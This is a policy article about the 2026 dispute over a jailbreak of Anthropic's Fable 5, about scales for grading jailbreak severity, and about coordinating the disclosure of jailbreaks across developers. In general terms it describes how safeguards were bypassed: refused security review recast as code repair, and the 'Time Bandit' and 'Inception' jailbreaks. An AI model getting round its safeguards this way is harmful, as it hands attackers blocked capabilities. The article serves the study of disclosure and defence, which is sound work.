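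Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations for defending computer systems. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public, with classifiers to block dangerous cybersecurity work. It considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Someone who got past all of Fable 5's safeguards could therefore have had much the same abilities as a Mythos 5 user.

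Officials soon learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of them. Researchers at several other companies had too, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS. At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control order to stop foreign nationals anywhere from using either model. The order covered even the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. A script that Willison had set to contact Fable 5 every minute stopped getting answers at 9:59 that evening, he writes in *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”* (2026).

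A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). CNAS writes that the department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model. If so, the government acted over a missing fix within three days of the launch, sooner than the seven days Project Zero allows for a flaw already under attack. Anthropic, however, says the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, though it had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order.

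Officials were also angry about the launch itself. Ten days before the order, the president had signed an executive order on advanced AI that provided for a clearinghouse to review new models. Review was supposedly voluntary, but officials accused Anthropic of releasing Fable 5 before the clearinghouse existed, according to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*. One official told Axios that the company had "screwed us".

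Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to GovConWire, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes the fix as one filter that targets one technique.

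### Was it a serious jailbreak?

The administration said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". That is a reason to believe the bypass worked, but it does not show how much harm anyone could do with it.

Anthropic argued that the harm was close to zero. The technique had led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, but Anthropic found that less capable models could identify them too. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Eight other models, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, all succeeded when Anthropic gave them the same task.

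Anthropic's statement on the day of the order had mentioned the vulnerabilities but not the exploit. The omission matters because Anthropic's list of cybersecurity uses puts exploit development under "high-risk dual use", which covers work that professionals do every day but that Fable 5 should refuse until Anthropic can tell who is asking. Anthropic nevertheless called the jailbreak minor, its term for one that gets past the block only on requests it refuses as a precaution. Its comparison with other models is good evidence that attackers gained little, but weaker evidence that the safeguard had worked as intended.

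Katie Moussouris, the bug bounty pioneer who runs Luta Security, denied that there had been a jailbreak. Anthropic had given her the report to assess, and she told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her. She explains, in passages reproduced by Willison, that the researchers used code with known or deliberately planted vulnerabilities. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it, and the researchers turned the results into test scripts through several manual steps. Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work. Programmers need to find a bug, fix it and confirm that the fix holds, and she argues that no developer can remove that ability from a model without making it worse at repairs.

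Her test scripts and Anthropic's exploit demonstration may well be the same thing, since one way to check a patch is to try the attack. That would explain how a defender and an official could read the same report so differently. It also means that the classifier cannot distinguish defense from attack using the code alone, because the difference is whose software the user is testing.

More than a hundred security experts and technology executives, including Moussouris, signed an open letter asking Lutnick and the National Cyber Director to lift the controls. They argued that other models could do the same work and that the order deprived defenders of good tools while Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. According to Techzine, Moussouris says she was the only outside expert to have read the report. The other signatories were therefore relying on what she and Anthropic had said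 about it, which makes their number weaker evidence about severity than it seems.

Reports that the government wanted safeguards nobody could bypass rest on thin evidence. The Decoder raised it as a possibility. The Axios article that Willison quotes listed such safeguards as one way to end the dispute, but noted that perfect resistance may be impossible. The other way, according to an unnamed source, was a change of attitude at Anthropic, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". In the end the government accepted much less than perfect resistance. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the government's own testers at CAISI thought both the new safeguards and the old ones, which had prompted the order, were extraordinarily strong.

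### Worse jailbreaks, no order

OpenAI's models had jailbreaks that seem more serious. In April 2026 the UK's AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours of starting to test it, according to CNAS. CNAS describes the US government's June order as the first of its kind, which implies that the government had not restricted GPT-5.5. The government also did not impose a similar restriction on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship, after Barton-Cooper and Gleave reported a universal jailbreak for it.

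Some of the difference may be reasonable. A narrow jailbreak of a very capable model can be more dangerous than a universal jailbreak of a weaker one. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* reports that OpenAI had also released the GPT-5.6 models in stages, apparently because of what had happened to Anthropic. And testers may succeed where the public would not, as when OpenAI switched off account bans for AISI.

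But AISI had also broken Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic documentation cited by CNAS, AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model acts on its own. Anthropic still said on 12 June that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. Both accounts can be true if AISI's jailbreak worked on too few kinds of request to count as universal, which again depends on who sets the threshold.

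The only comparison under equal conditions found little difference between the two companies. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's testers attacked Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in July and estimated that a universal jailbreak of either, if one existed, would probably cost an attacker more than $14,000. An attack that worked on Grok 4.5 in every area they tested cost $58. If Washington had ranked models by how easily an attacker could break them, it probably would not have started with Fable 5.

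### Two scales for cyber jailbreaks

When it announced Fable 5's return, Anthropic proposed that the industry agree on a way to grade jailbreaks. It soon published a fuller draft, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. Tom's Hardware and Kumari's *Explained* list the same four factors, which closely match Anthropic's.

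| | Anthropic's CJS | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| What an attacker gains over existing tools | Capability gain, up to 4 for expert-level output with severe consequences | Capability gain, up to 3 for abilities close to those of the model without safeguards |
| How many kinds of attack it works for | Breadth: 0 if it works on only one vulnerability | Capability scope: 0 for one fixed action or target, 3 for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
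| How little skill and effort it takes | Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment: 3 if a novice can use it for an automated attack |
| How easily an attacker can get it | Discoverability: 0 if a trusted finder keeps it confidential, full marks if it is public | Ease of discovery: 0 if it takes great expense or privileged access, 3 if anyone can look it up |
| Overall grade | CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical) | Low to critical |

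On Anthropic's scale, the four scores add up to a provisional level, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Graders may raise this level but never lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it: the model has produced something alarming in its own right, such as an unknown critical vulnerability in widely used software; the jailbreak is worse when combined with other unfixed flaws; or the developer has no way to mitigate it soon. The third reason means that a jailbreak the developer can't fix soon should get a higher grade than an identical one it can.

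The Forum groups the first two factors as severity and the last two as likelihood, and adds the results. Capability gain then sets a minimum and a maximum for the total. Anthropic has a similar rule at the bottom of its scale, where a jailbreak with no capability gain is rated CJS-0 whatever its other scores.

Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used logging software. If a jailbroken model had discovered it in December 2021, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. A jailbreak that gets a model to find it today scores nothing, because every security scanner can already detect it.

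By the same reasoning, the Fable 5 jailbreak would probably be a CJS-0, given Anthropic's tests on other models. Anthropic wrote the scale after the dispute, and the factor that can override all the others is the one Anthropic had relied on in its defence. That does not make the factor wrong, and CNAS, which has no model to defend, also proposes a scale that separates capabilities attackers already have from those they could not otherwise get. Tom's Hardware finds the Forum's scale "strikingly similar" to Anthropic's but could not confirm whether Anthropic had helped write the Forum's.

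### Scoring a report

Both scales cover only cyberattacks, so neither applies to Hanne's chemistry jailbreak. Suppose instead that Tomas, a security consultant, gets a model to find a kind of vulnerability that no other available model can find. The jailbroken model performs about as well as it would without safeguards. His method works only for that task, needs constant expert guidance, and took him months to develop with a tester's account. He reports it and tells nobody else.

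The table applies the Forum's four scores to Tomas's jailbreak at three moments.

| | When Tomas reports it | After someone publishes an automated version | After a free model can do the same work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Capability scope | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ease of deployment | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Ease of discovery | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Simple total | 3 | 9 | 6 |

In the last column the total of 6 no longer counts, because a capability gain of zero lowers the whole grade. The jailbreak has gone from alarming to negligible, even though the developer has repaired nothing. If a developer delays a fix for long enough, the grade may therefore fall by itself. The Forum stresses that a zero doesn't mean developers can ignore the flaw, only that their usual policies and security ratings should cover it.

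The middle column creates a different problem for Tomas. Keeping his method private helps keep the initial grade low, and a low grade may put his report at the back of the queue. If the developer then does nothing and he publishes the method, the grade rises as a result. A developer could avoid this by also recording what the grade would be if the method became public, and using that grade to decide how urgently to act.

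The scales also have to settle what counts as an existing tool. If a competitor's jailbroken model counted, a jailbreak that worked on every company's model would score nothing on any of them. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, the scoring method of a third-party bounty scheme, goes the other way and gives a jailbreak more points for affecting more companies. 0DIN scores four things from 0 to 1 and combines them:

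score = 10 × (0.25 × share of companies affected + 0.15 × share of models affected + 0.3 × share of forbidden subjects it works on + 0.3 × quality of the answers)

In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak that affects 3 of 5 companies, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 subjects, with answers of 80 per cent quality, gets 6.95 out of 10. The score does not include capability gain, so Tomas's jailbreak, which works on one model for one task, would rate low even at a time when nothing else could match it.

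### What software companies learned from CVSS

Anthropic based its proposal on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each software vulnerability a score from 0 to 10. Vendors, security teams and regulators have used it for nearly two decades to tell each other how bad a flaw is. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes CVSS as a useful common language but a poor way to decide what to fix first.

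CVSS rates a flaw in isolation, regardless of whether attackers are using it, whether they can reach the affected machine or how much the owner depends on that machine. Resilient Cyber cites research which found that choosing repairs by CVSS severity alone worked no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since dropped CVSS as the basis for federal repair deadlines in favour of a method that accounts for such circumstances. Another system, EPSS, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days.

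The jailbreak scales avoid part of this problem, because half of each concerns how easily attackers could obtain and use the method, but they leave out where the model is running. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot. CNAS's proposed scale comes a little closer by including "depth", which separates jailbreaks that work for one exchange from those that last through a long task. But only the company that deploys the agent knows what the agent can reach, and Resilient Cyber expects most companies won't adjust the scores, just as most never did with CVSS.

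A single number can also hide a disagreement that separate scores would show. The government and Anthropic might have agreed in June that the Fable 5 jailbreak was narrow and easy to use, but disagreed about capability gain. They could then have tested that point by giving the same task to other models.

### Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened its public programme on HackerOne for reporting cyber jailbreaks in the model. The programme is unpaid and lets finders publish once they have agreed the timing. Anthropic also promised to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports round the clock and to notify the government quickly of any significant jailbreak.

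A finder can use Anthropic's published list of uses to predict roughly how the company will view a report. Prohibited uses are at the top, including ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, and developing malicious software. High-risk dual use includes breaking into systems and finding vulnerabilities that other models can't find. Anthropic also blocks a large share of low-risk requests, but a jailbreak that reaches only those is minor. Getting Fable 5 to reveal its standing instructions does not count, since Anthropic publishes them itself, and the cyber classifiers do not cover ordinary fraud.

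For the most serious jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic says it will start deploying preliminary mitigations immediately "upon confirmation of severity". It sets no comparable times for less serious ones. The promise takes effect only once Anthropic agrees that the jailbreak is severe, so a dispute over severity delays the fix. Project Zero's deadlines run from the day of the report, so the same dispute would leave a vendor less time to fix the flaw.

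### Should developers grade their own flaws?

Developers have practical reasons to grade the severity of jailbreaks themselves. They can run the model with its safeguards off to see what an attacker would gain, check their records to see whether anyone has used the method, and start the same day. An outsider would need their help with all three.

Developers also benefit from a low grade. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that developers like to advertise how well their models withstand outside testing, so admitting to a universal jailbreak is embarrassing. Many developers keep their criteria private, and a report that one company puts in its top category might barely interest another. Even developers that listen to FAR.AI's findings dispute how severe they are. This account comes from finders, who have their own reasons to exaggerate, since a higher grade can bring them more money and credit.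 Without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether finders are overstating the severity or developers are understating it.

A shared scale helps only if the people applying it are willing to reach unwelcome results. Resilient Cyber argues that a scale owned by AI developers will meet the same distrust as a scoring system run by software vendors. It prefers an established standards group and favours OWASP, a non-profit that already has a scoring project for AI vulnerabilities. Its author acknowledges being a founding member of that project. Representatives of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are also founding members, so giving OWASP the scale would make these companies' influence less direct but would not remove it.

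CNAS would have the government decide how serious a jailbreak is. CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports, reproduce each attack, try it on other companies' models, rate its severity and decide what to make public. They could compare models that no single developer can fully test. But a government that can also take a model off the market would be both judge and enforcer, and an agency, instead of a company, would control what the finder can publish.

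Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a smaller change. Each developer would publish criteria detailed enough for a specialist to apply, and a finder who disagreed with a grade could appeal to an independent expert. The developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include the decision in published totals. Readers could then spot regular undergrading from the totals, even if each jailbreak stayed secret.

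If Tomas's developer gave him a zero for capability gain, the expert could ask which existing tools do the same work and test them. The rest of the grade would be harder to check, especially how long another attacker would need to find the method. The expert would also need access to the model without safeguards and to answers that may be dangerous to share, so the developer could obstruct an appeal by withholding either.

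Moussouris's review of the Fable 5 report was the closest thing to such an appeal in June. She was well qualified and says she was unpaid, but Anthropic chose her, and only after the dispute had begun. Officials might have found the same conclusion harder to dismiss if it had come from a reviewer both sides had accepted in advance. That reviewer would also have needed to work fast, since Anthropic had less than five hours between the order and the shutdown.

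## Who coordinates when one flaw affects several developers?

After one developer blocks a jailbreak, an attacker can still try the same messages on a competitor's model. The competitor could block them too if someone told the company that they work, but usually nobody is responsible for passing this on.

### Why flaws transfer between models

A flaw in one AI system often turns up in others with similar training data or a similar architecture, as Ruth Appel explains in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025). The large developers train their models on much of the same public text and teach them to refuse in broadly similar ways, so one approach can get past the refusals of several models. Some products also share a model. Longpre and colleagues point out that people use Claude through Anthropic's website, through its API and inside other companies' products, such as the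 code editor Cursor. Cursor's staff may therefore need to hear about a jailbreak of Claude.

A jailbreak that works on one model may well fail on another. In FAR.AI's tests, the same methods broke two models and failed on two others. The *AI Security Leaderboard* attributes the strongest safeguards to more than a year of work on layered defences. A jailbreak might fool the model and still fail because a classifier blocks the answer. Hanne, the invented chemist, cannot tell from her success with one model which others are at risk. Someone has to test each of them, and if she does it herself, she will break several more companies' usage policies.

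A developer that receives a flaw report is unlikely to warn other developers. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. Eight of the twelve reporting systems they compared had some process for sharing reports with other organisations. These included the security schemes of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but those schemes generally direct jailbreak reports to other channels. OpenAI's separate form for reporting harmful content had no process for sharing reports.

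### What a finder has to improvise

Researchers repeatedly asked Longpre's team where to report a flaw that affected several developers. The answer was often to file a separate report with each one. The developers' forms ask for different things and have between 7 and 53 fields, so researchers have to repeat much of the work for each report.

Timing is harder to handle than paperwork. Suppose Hanne's jailbreak works on three models. One developer blocks it in two days and wants to announce the fix, another needs a month, and the third never replies. If the first developer publishes, attackers learn to try the other two models, but waiting for the third developer would mean never publishing. Hanne has to negotiate a common date with companies that may not know who else she has told. If she found the jailbreak in a private bounty, her confidentiality agreement may forbid her from contacting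 the others.

FAR.AI handled a similar problem itself. Before it released the *AI Security Leaderboard*, it gave frontier developers an unredacted version so that they could correct errors and improve their safeguards. The public version leaves out operational details, and anyone else who wants the full version has to apply for it. But FAR.AI already tests models for developers and knows whom to contact.

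In July 2026 Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous jailbreaker, claimed to have a universal jailbreak and decided to withhold it. Outsiders cannot check that a withheld jailbreak exists, and developers cannot block a method they have never seen. Without a coordinator, the finder has to decide alone whom to tell privately, how much proof each company needs, and what would have to change before publication is safe.

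### CERT/CC's first jailbreak notes

When a software flaw affects several vendors, CERT/CC notifies each one, invites a statement and publishes a single note covering them all. Each vendor has its own entry in the note, showing when CERT/CC notified it and whether its products are affected. In 2025 CERT/CC used the same format for jailbreaks.

The first case involved only one company. According to CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), Dave Kuszmar reported a jailbreak called "Time Bandit" that got ChatGPT to help with weapons, drugs and other forbidden subjects. CERT/CC reproduced it. ChatGPT removed the tester's message for violating its usage policies, then answered it anyway, several times in a row. One form of the jailbreak worked without an account, which would make it harder for OpenAI to stop repeat offenders with bans.

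CERT/CC notified OpenAI on 16 December 2024 and published its note on 30 January 2025, 45 days later, its standard limit. The note describes the flaw as mitigated and quotes an OpenAI spokesperson, who thanked the finder and said the company was constantly working to make its models more robust, but did not say what it had changed. OpenAI's own entry in the note still lists its status as "Unknown" and contains no statement from the company.

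Three months later, CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) described two jailbreaks that each affected services from several developers. Kuszmar's jailbreak, which he named "Inception", affected eight services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral. Jacob Liddle's affected all of these except Meta AI. Almost exactly the same wording worked on each service, which CERT/CC took as a sign of a systemic weakness. It considered each jailbreak low in severity on its own but thought their reach increased the risk.

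The companies had very different amounts of warning before CERT/CC published the note on 25 April 2025.

| Company | Date notified | Days before publication | Statement in the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | None |
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | Yes, dated 27 March |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 | None |
| X, for Grok | 8 April | 17 | None |
| Microsoft, for Copilot | No entry | Unknown | No entry |

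When all companies face the same publication date, the last one told has the least time to act. X had about a third as much time as OpenAI. The note gives no reason for the delay in telling X or for the lack of an entry for Microsoft. The delay could have come from trouble finding the right contact or from a late discovery that Grok was affected. Copilot used OpenAI's models, so Microsoft may have heard through OpenAI, but there is no record of it.

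The note also contradicts itself about the repairs. Its summary states that various companies had provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreak, but the note includes only DeepSeek's statement, which does not claim a fix. DeepSeek replied that its model had made up the "internal parameters" and "system prompt" in the example the company received, so no real information had leaked. It classed the report as "a traditional jailbreak attack" rather than a vulnerability in the system's architecture, and promised to keep improving the model's protection.

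DeepSeek's entry for Kuszmar's jailbreak reads "Not Affected", apparently because of that reply, even though the same note lists DeepSeek among the services the jailbreak works on. The company had disputed whether a jailbreak counts as the kind of flaw CERT/CC was asking about, but had not denied that this one worked. The form has no option for this answer because software vendors and coordinators usually agree on what "affected" means.

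The version of the note that CERT/CC publishes for automated tools is even more confusing. Its product list contains only DeepSeek, marked as not affected. A program that relied on that list would find no affected products, although the accompanying text names eight.

Both notes describe in general terms how the jailbreaks work, without printing a complete set of messages. This is more than participants in Anthropic's or OpenAI's private bounties may reveal without permission. Neither note gives the date of a fix, the kind of change a company made or the result of any test afterwards, so anyone who later retests one of these jailbreaks has no published result to compare with.

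Still, unlike any single developer, CERT/CC brought one report to at least seven companies and published on its own authority, without statements from six of them.

### Do jailbreaks get CVE numbers?

Neither note gives a CVE number for its jailbreaks. The April note identifies each jailbreak only by CERT/CC's own reference number. This is consistent with the narrow CVE definition of a vulnerability and with OpenAI's practice of keeping jailbreaks out of the CVE catalogue.

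Cattell and colleagues describe an earlier case, a flaw that researchers found in 2019 in Cylance's antivirus software, which used a machine-learning model to recognise malicious programs. The flaw let attackers get malware past the model. CERT/CC published a note, but the flaw received no CVE number. In 2024 Cattell's team knew of only two CVE entries for flaws in machine-learning systems. That count excludes ordinary programming errors in model-building software such as TensorFlow and PyTorch. Those errors do get CVE numbers.

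A shared reference number lets several companies confirm that they are discussing the same flaw. Without one, Hanne's jailbreak might have a different case number at each developer, and an outsider who read that two of them had fixed "a biosecurity bypass" could not tell whether they meant hers. CERT/CC's reference numbers can serve this purpose, but only for reports that reach CERT/CC.

### How FLARE-AI sends one report to many places

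FLARE-AI, which researchers from several universities released in July 2026, is meant to save people from writing the same report repeatedly. They fill in one form and get a machine-readable report that they can send to several organisations.

Based on Hanne's answers to the opening questions about harm and bad intent, the form classifies her report as a vulnerability report and shows only the questions that apply. Another opening question concerns child sexual abuse material. The form does not accept such reports and directs the user to the proper authorities, since even possessing the evidence may be illegal. Six fields are compulsory and up to 30 are available. Hanne can say whether and when she plans to publish, which matters to anyone coordinating an embargo. Of the existing forms that Longpre and colleagues examined, only those of CERT/CC and Google's security scheme had a question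 about publication plans.

Hanne also names the affected models. FLARE-AI uses her answers to suggest recipients, including developers, coordinators such as CERT/CC, and incident databases. She can change the selection, or download the report and send it herself. FLARE-AI is designed to give the full technical details to developers and only the public information to incident databases.

FLARE-AI does not test Hanne's jailbreak on other models, so the form can suggest only the developers of models she knows to be affected. Sending one report to five companies also does not make them agree on a publication date, so someone still has to coordinate them. According to CMU, which hosts CERT/CC, an organisation that receives a FLARE-AI report can either deal with the flaw directly or coordinate the response among the affected companies. If the report goes only to developers, Hanne has to coordinate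 the response herself.

There is little evidence of how well the tool works in practice. Longpre and colleagues had security researchers use early versions to report real flaws they had already found, then fixed the parts that confused them. They leave its effect on the number of reports and the speed of triage to future research. Their paper describes a choice of dozens of recipients, but the demonstration version could send reports directly to only "a few organizations", according to MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the project early-stage and note that it depends on developers choosing to engage with it. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design, which is encouraging but does not commit anyone to act on the reports.

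### Three proposals for a coordinator

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, calls for developers to adopt programmes that can coordinate the disclosure of flaws that transfer between systems. The proposal includes a Disclosure Coordination Center, which Stanford HAI describes as a public clearinghouse for known flaws and developers' efforts to fix them. Bugcrowd, the bounty platform OpenAI uses, supports the idea and suggests the center could also manage publication dates.

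Cattell and colleagues propose an independent panel to settle disputes between finders and developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a clearinghouse that would manage a jailbreak report from submission to publication and pay the finder from a fund supported by developers.

| | Disclosure Coordination Center | Adjudication panel | Clearinghouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report? | The center, which routes it | The developer; the panel hears appeals | The clearinghouse |
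| Who judges it? | Not specified in Stanford HAI's outline | The developer, then the panel | The clearinghouse, with outside specialists |
| Who is told? | Affected developers, and the public through a record of known flaws | The developer and the finder; in some cases the public | All affected developers and relevant government bodies at once; the public later |
| Who can force publication? | Not specified in Stanford HAI's outline | The panel can decide that a flaw warrants it | The finder can publish when the embargo ends, with the clearinghouse's support |

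The panel would help most when a developer rejects a valid report. Under Cattell's scheme, a developer could reject Hanne's report because her examples do not show what she claims, the behaviour falls outside the model's stated scope, or her sample is statistically misleading. She could then appeal to the panel, which could examine confidential data that the developer would not show her. If the data did not refute her claim, the panel could recognise the flaw, which would start the repair process.

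But the panel judges each report against one developer's description of one model. If Hanne's jailbreak worked on five models, she might need five appeals, and could win some and lose others because some developers had promised stronger safeguards. Cattell's team tested the panel at DEF CON, a hacker conference, in 2024. Longpre and colleagues think the event showed that structured outside testing can work at scale, though Avijit Ghosh co-wrote both papers. The trial covered only one system, so it did not test how such a panel would handle a flaw shared by several developers.

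Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearinghouse that would notify every affected company at the same time, so none would start 33 days after the others, as X did. It would grade the jailbreak once for all of them and publish how long each developer took to fix its model. Customers and governments could then compare developers without learning the jailbreak method.

Their plan would require identity checks for everyone who submits a report, but some finders want to stay anonymous because their testing breaks developers' rules. Those finders already have few places to report flaws, since only three of the twelve existing systems that Longpre and colleagues compared allowed anonymity. Developers would also pay the bounties and help write the grading criteria, which could make the clearinghouse reluctant to offend them unless it had other funding.

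All three schemes need developers to cooperate on repairs, but publication needs less cooperation. CERT/CC published its April note without waiting for every company to comment, and an equally independent clearinghouse could do the same. That is a good reason to extend CERT/CC's work before creating a rival. CERT/CC's notes lacked a common test on each model, before and after the repair, and a way to record that a company accepts the jailbreak works but denies it is a vulnerability.

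### What developers tell one another

The largest American developers already have a private channel for sharing information about flaws. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a voluntary agreement to share information about flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities in advanced models, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement explicitly covers jailbreaks.

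The agreement limits what a company may do with a competitor's information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety or security, including improving safeguards, testing models and repairing a company's own systems. The Forum also built legal and technical arrangements to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law. Rivals who regularly exchange confidential information can attract antitrust investigations.

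The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, from February 2026, reports that members have shared collections of jailbreaks through the channel. In May the Forum added that the exchanges had led to concrete improvements at member companies. If Hanne reported her jailbreak to one member, that company could use the channel to warn the other five.

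Hanne would have no way of knowing whether it had. The Forum's updates do not give the number of jailbreaks shared, the companies that shared them, or how long the recipients took to act. They also omit the text of the agreement, so outsiders cannot check whether a member that receives a report about a competitor's model must pass it on. The sharing is voluntary, which suggests that members have no such duty. The updates describe no role for outside finders in deciding what members share.

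The Forum also does not include three of the eight companies whose services appear in CERT/CC's April note: DeepSeek, Mistral and the company behind Grok. In February 2026 the Forum announced that it intended to try sharing with other frontier developers, and in May it was still working on this. Until it succeeds, a jailbreak could stop working on members' models but still work on others, and a member that shares a flaw through the Forum may wrongly assume that everyone affected knows.

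The Forum has a reasonable case for some of the secrecy, arguing that companies will share less if doing so exposes them to regulators, lawsuits or competitors. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the channel but want figures on how much members use it. Totals for the whole group would meet most of that request without identifying the company that disclosed a weakness, and would show whether members share reports steadily or send a few large files a year.

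### Would a central store be too dangerous?

A collection of unfixed jailbreaks would be useful to attackers, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that centralising reports could create a target. FLARE-AI avoids a central store by letting finders generate a report without saving it on the project's server.

This reduces the danger but does not remove it, because every recipient keeps a copy. Suppose eight developers receive Hanne's report, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of leaking it during the embargo. The chance that at least one leaks it is 1 − 0.98^8, or about 15 per cent. For a single report, adding a coordinator with the same chance of a leak raises this only slightly, to about 17 per cent.

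A clearinghouse that stores flaw reports for many developers would be a large target for theft. A thief who broke in might get working attacks on all of those developers' models, instead of the jailbreaks for one company's models that a break-in at a single developer would yield. Developers of hosted models could block the stolen messages quickly if they heard about the theft, but downloaded copies of open-weight models would stay exposed.

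However, developers already keep large collections of the reports they receive, and the Forum's members have exchanged collections with one another. Without a clearinghouse, those collections would still exist, with less outside scrutiny than a public institution would probably face.

A coordinator could also hold less information. Hanne could encrypt her messages so that only the affected developers could read them, leaving the coordinator with only the case number, the companies and the dates. That would be enough to arrange an embargo and show which companies had missed its deadline. But a coordinator that cannot read a jailbreak cannot grade it, test it on other models or check a repair. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearinghouse would need to read the reports, and it might also host shared data for training classifiers, which would make it an even more attractive target. Cattell and colleagues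 want the examples kept after a repair so that the test can be run again on later models.

The danger of having a coordinator collect jailbreaks depends mostly on what it stores and for how long. It could keep the case record permanently and put the working jailbreak messages in a separate system that is offline except during tests. The number of unfixed jailbreaks in that system would depend on how fast developers fixed them. If 10 reports arrived each month and a fix took one month on average, the system would hold about 10 unfixed jailbreaks at a time. If fixes took six months, it would hold about 60.

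## What does the law require after a flaw is reported?

Suppose Hanne, the invented chemist, reports a working jailbreak, nobody has yet been harmed, and the developer does nothing. Four laws could apply: the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. None of them requires the developer to tell the authorities, because a working jailbreak alone is not among the events they list. It is less clear whether the developer must fix it, especially in the EU.

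| Law | Events a company must report | Limit for the first report | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | A vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, or a severe security incident | 24 hours | Reporting duties apply; repair duties start on 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act | A serious incident, such as a death | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | Applies |
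| SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Applies |
| RAISE Act | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) will make much of coordinated disclosure compulsory for companies that sell software or connected devices. From December 2027 they must have a disclosure policy, give finders a contact address and fix vulnerabilities "without delay", given the risk they pose. They must normally keep doing so for at least five years. After releasing a security update, they must also publicly describe the flaw and its severity, though they may wait until users have had a chance to install the update. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

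The act sets no number of days for a repair, so a regulator would have to argue what "without delay" means in each case. Products already on the market in December 2027 are exempt from the repair duties unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them later. AI developers replace their models so often that this exemption probably won't protect them for long.

The reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. They cover a vulnerability only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it without the system owner's permission. Hanne is not a malicious actor, so her report does not trigger them. If the developer later learned that a criminal was using the same jailbreak, and the act covered its product, it would have to send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. Both go to a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The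 law firm Addleshaw Goddard warns that a customer complaint or a media report can be enough to make a company aware of the exploitation.

The final report is due 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available. A developer that never produces such a measure never reaches that deadline, although the response team can ask for interim reports. The developer must also warn affected users, and the response team may warn them if the developer doesn't. Finders may voluntarily report vulnerabilities to the authorities, so Hanne could at least make sure somebody outside the company knew about the flaw.

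### Does the act cover a hosted chatbot?

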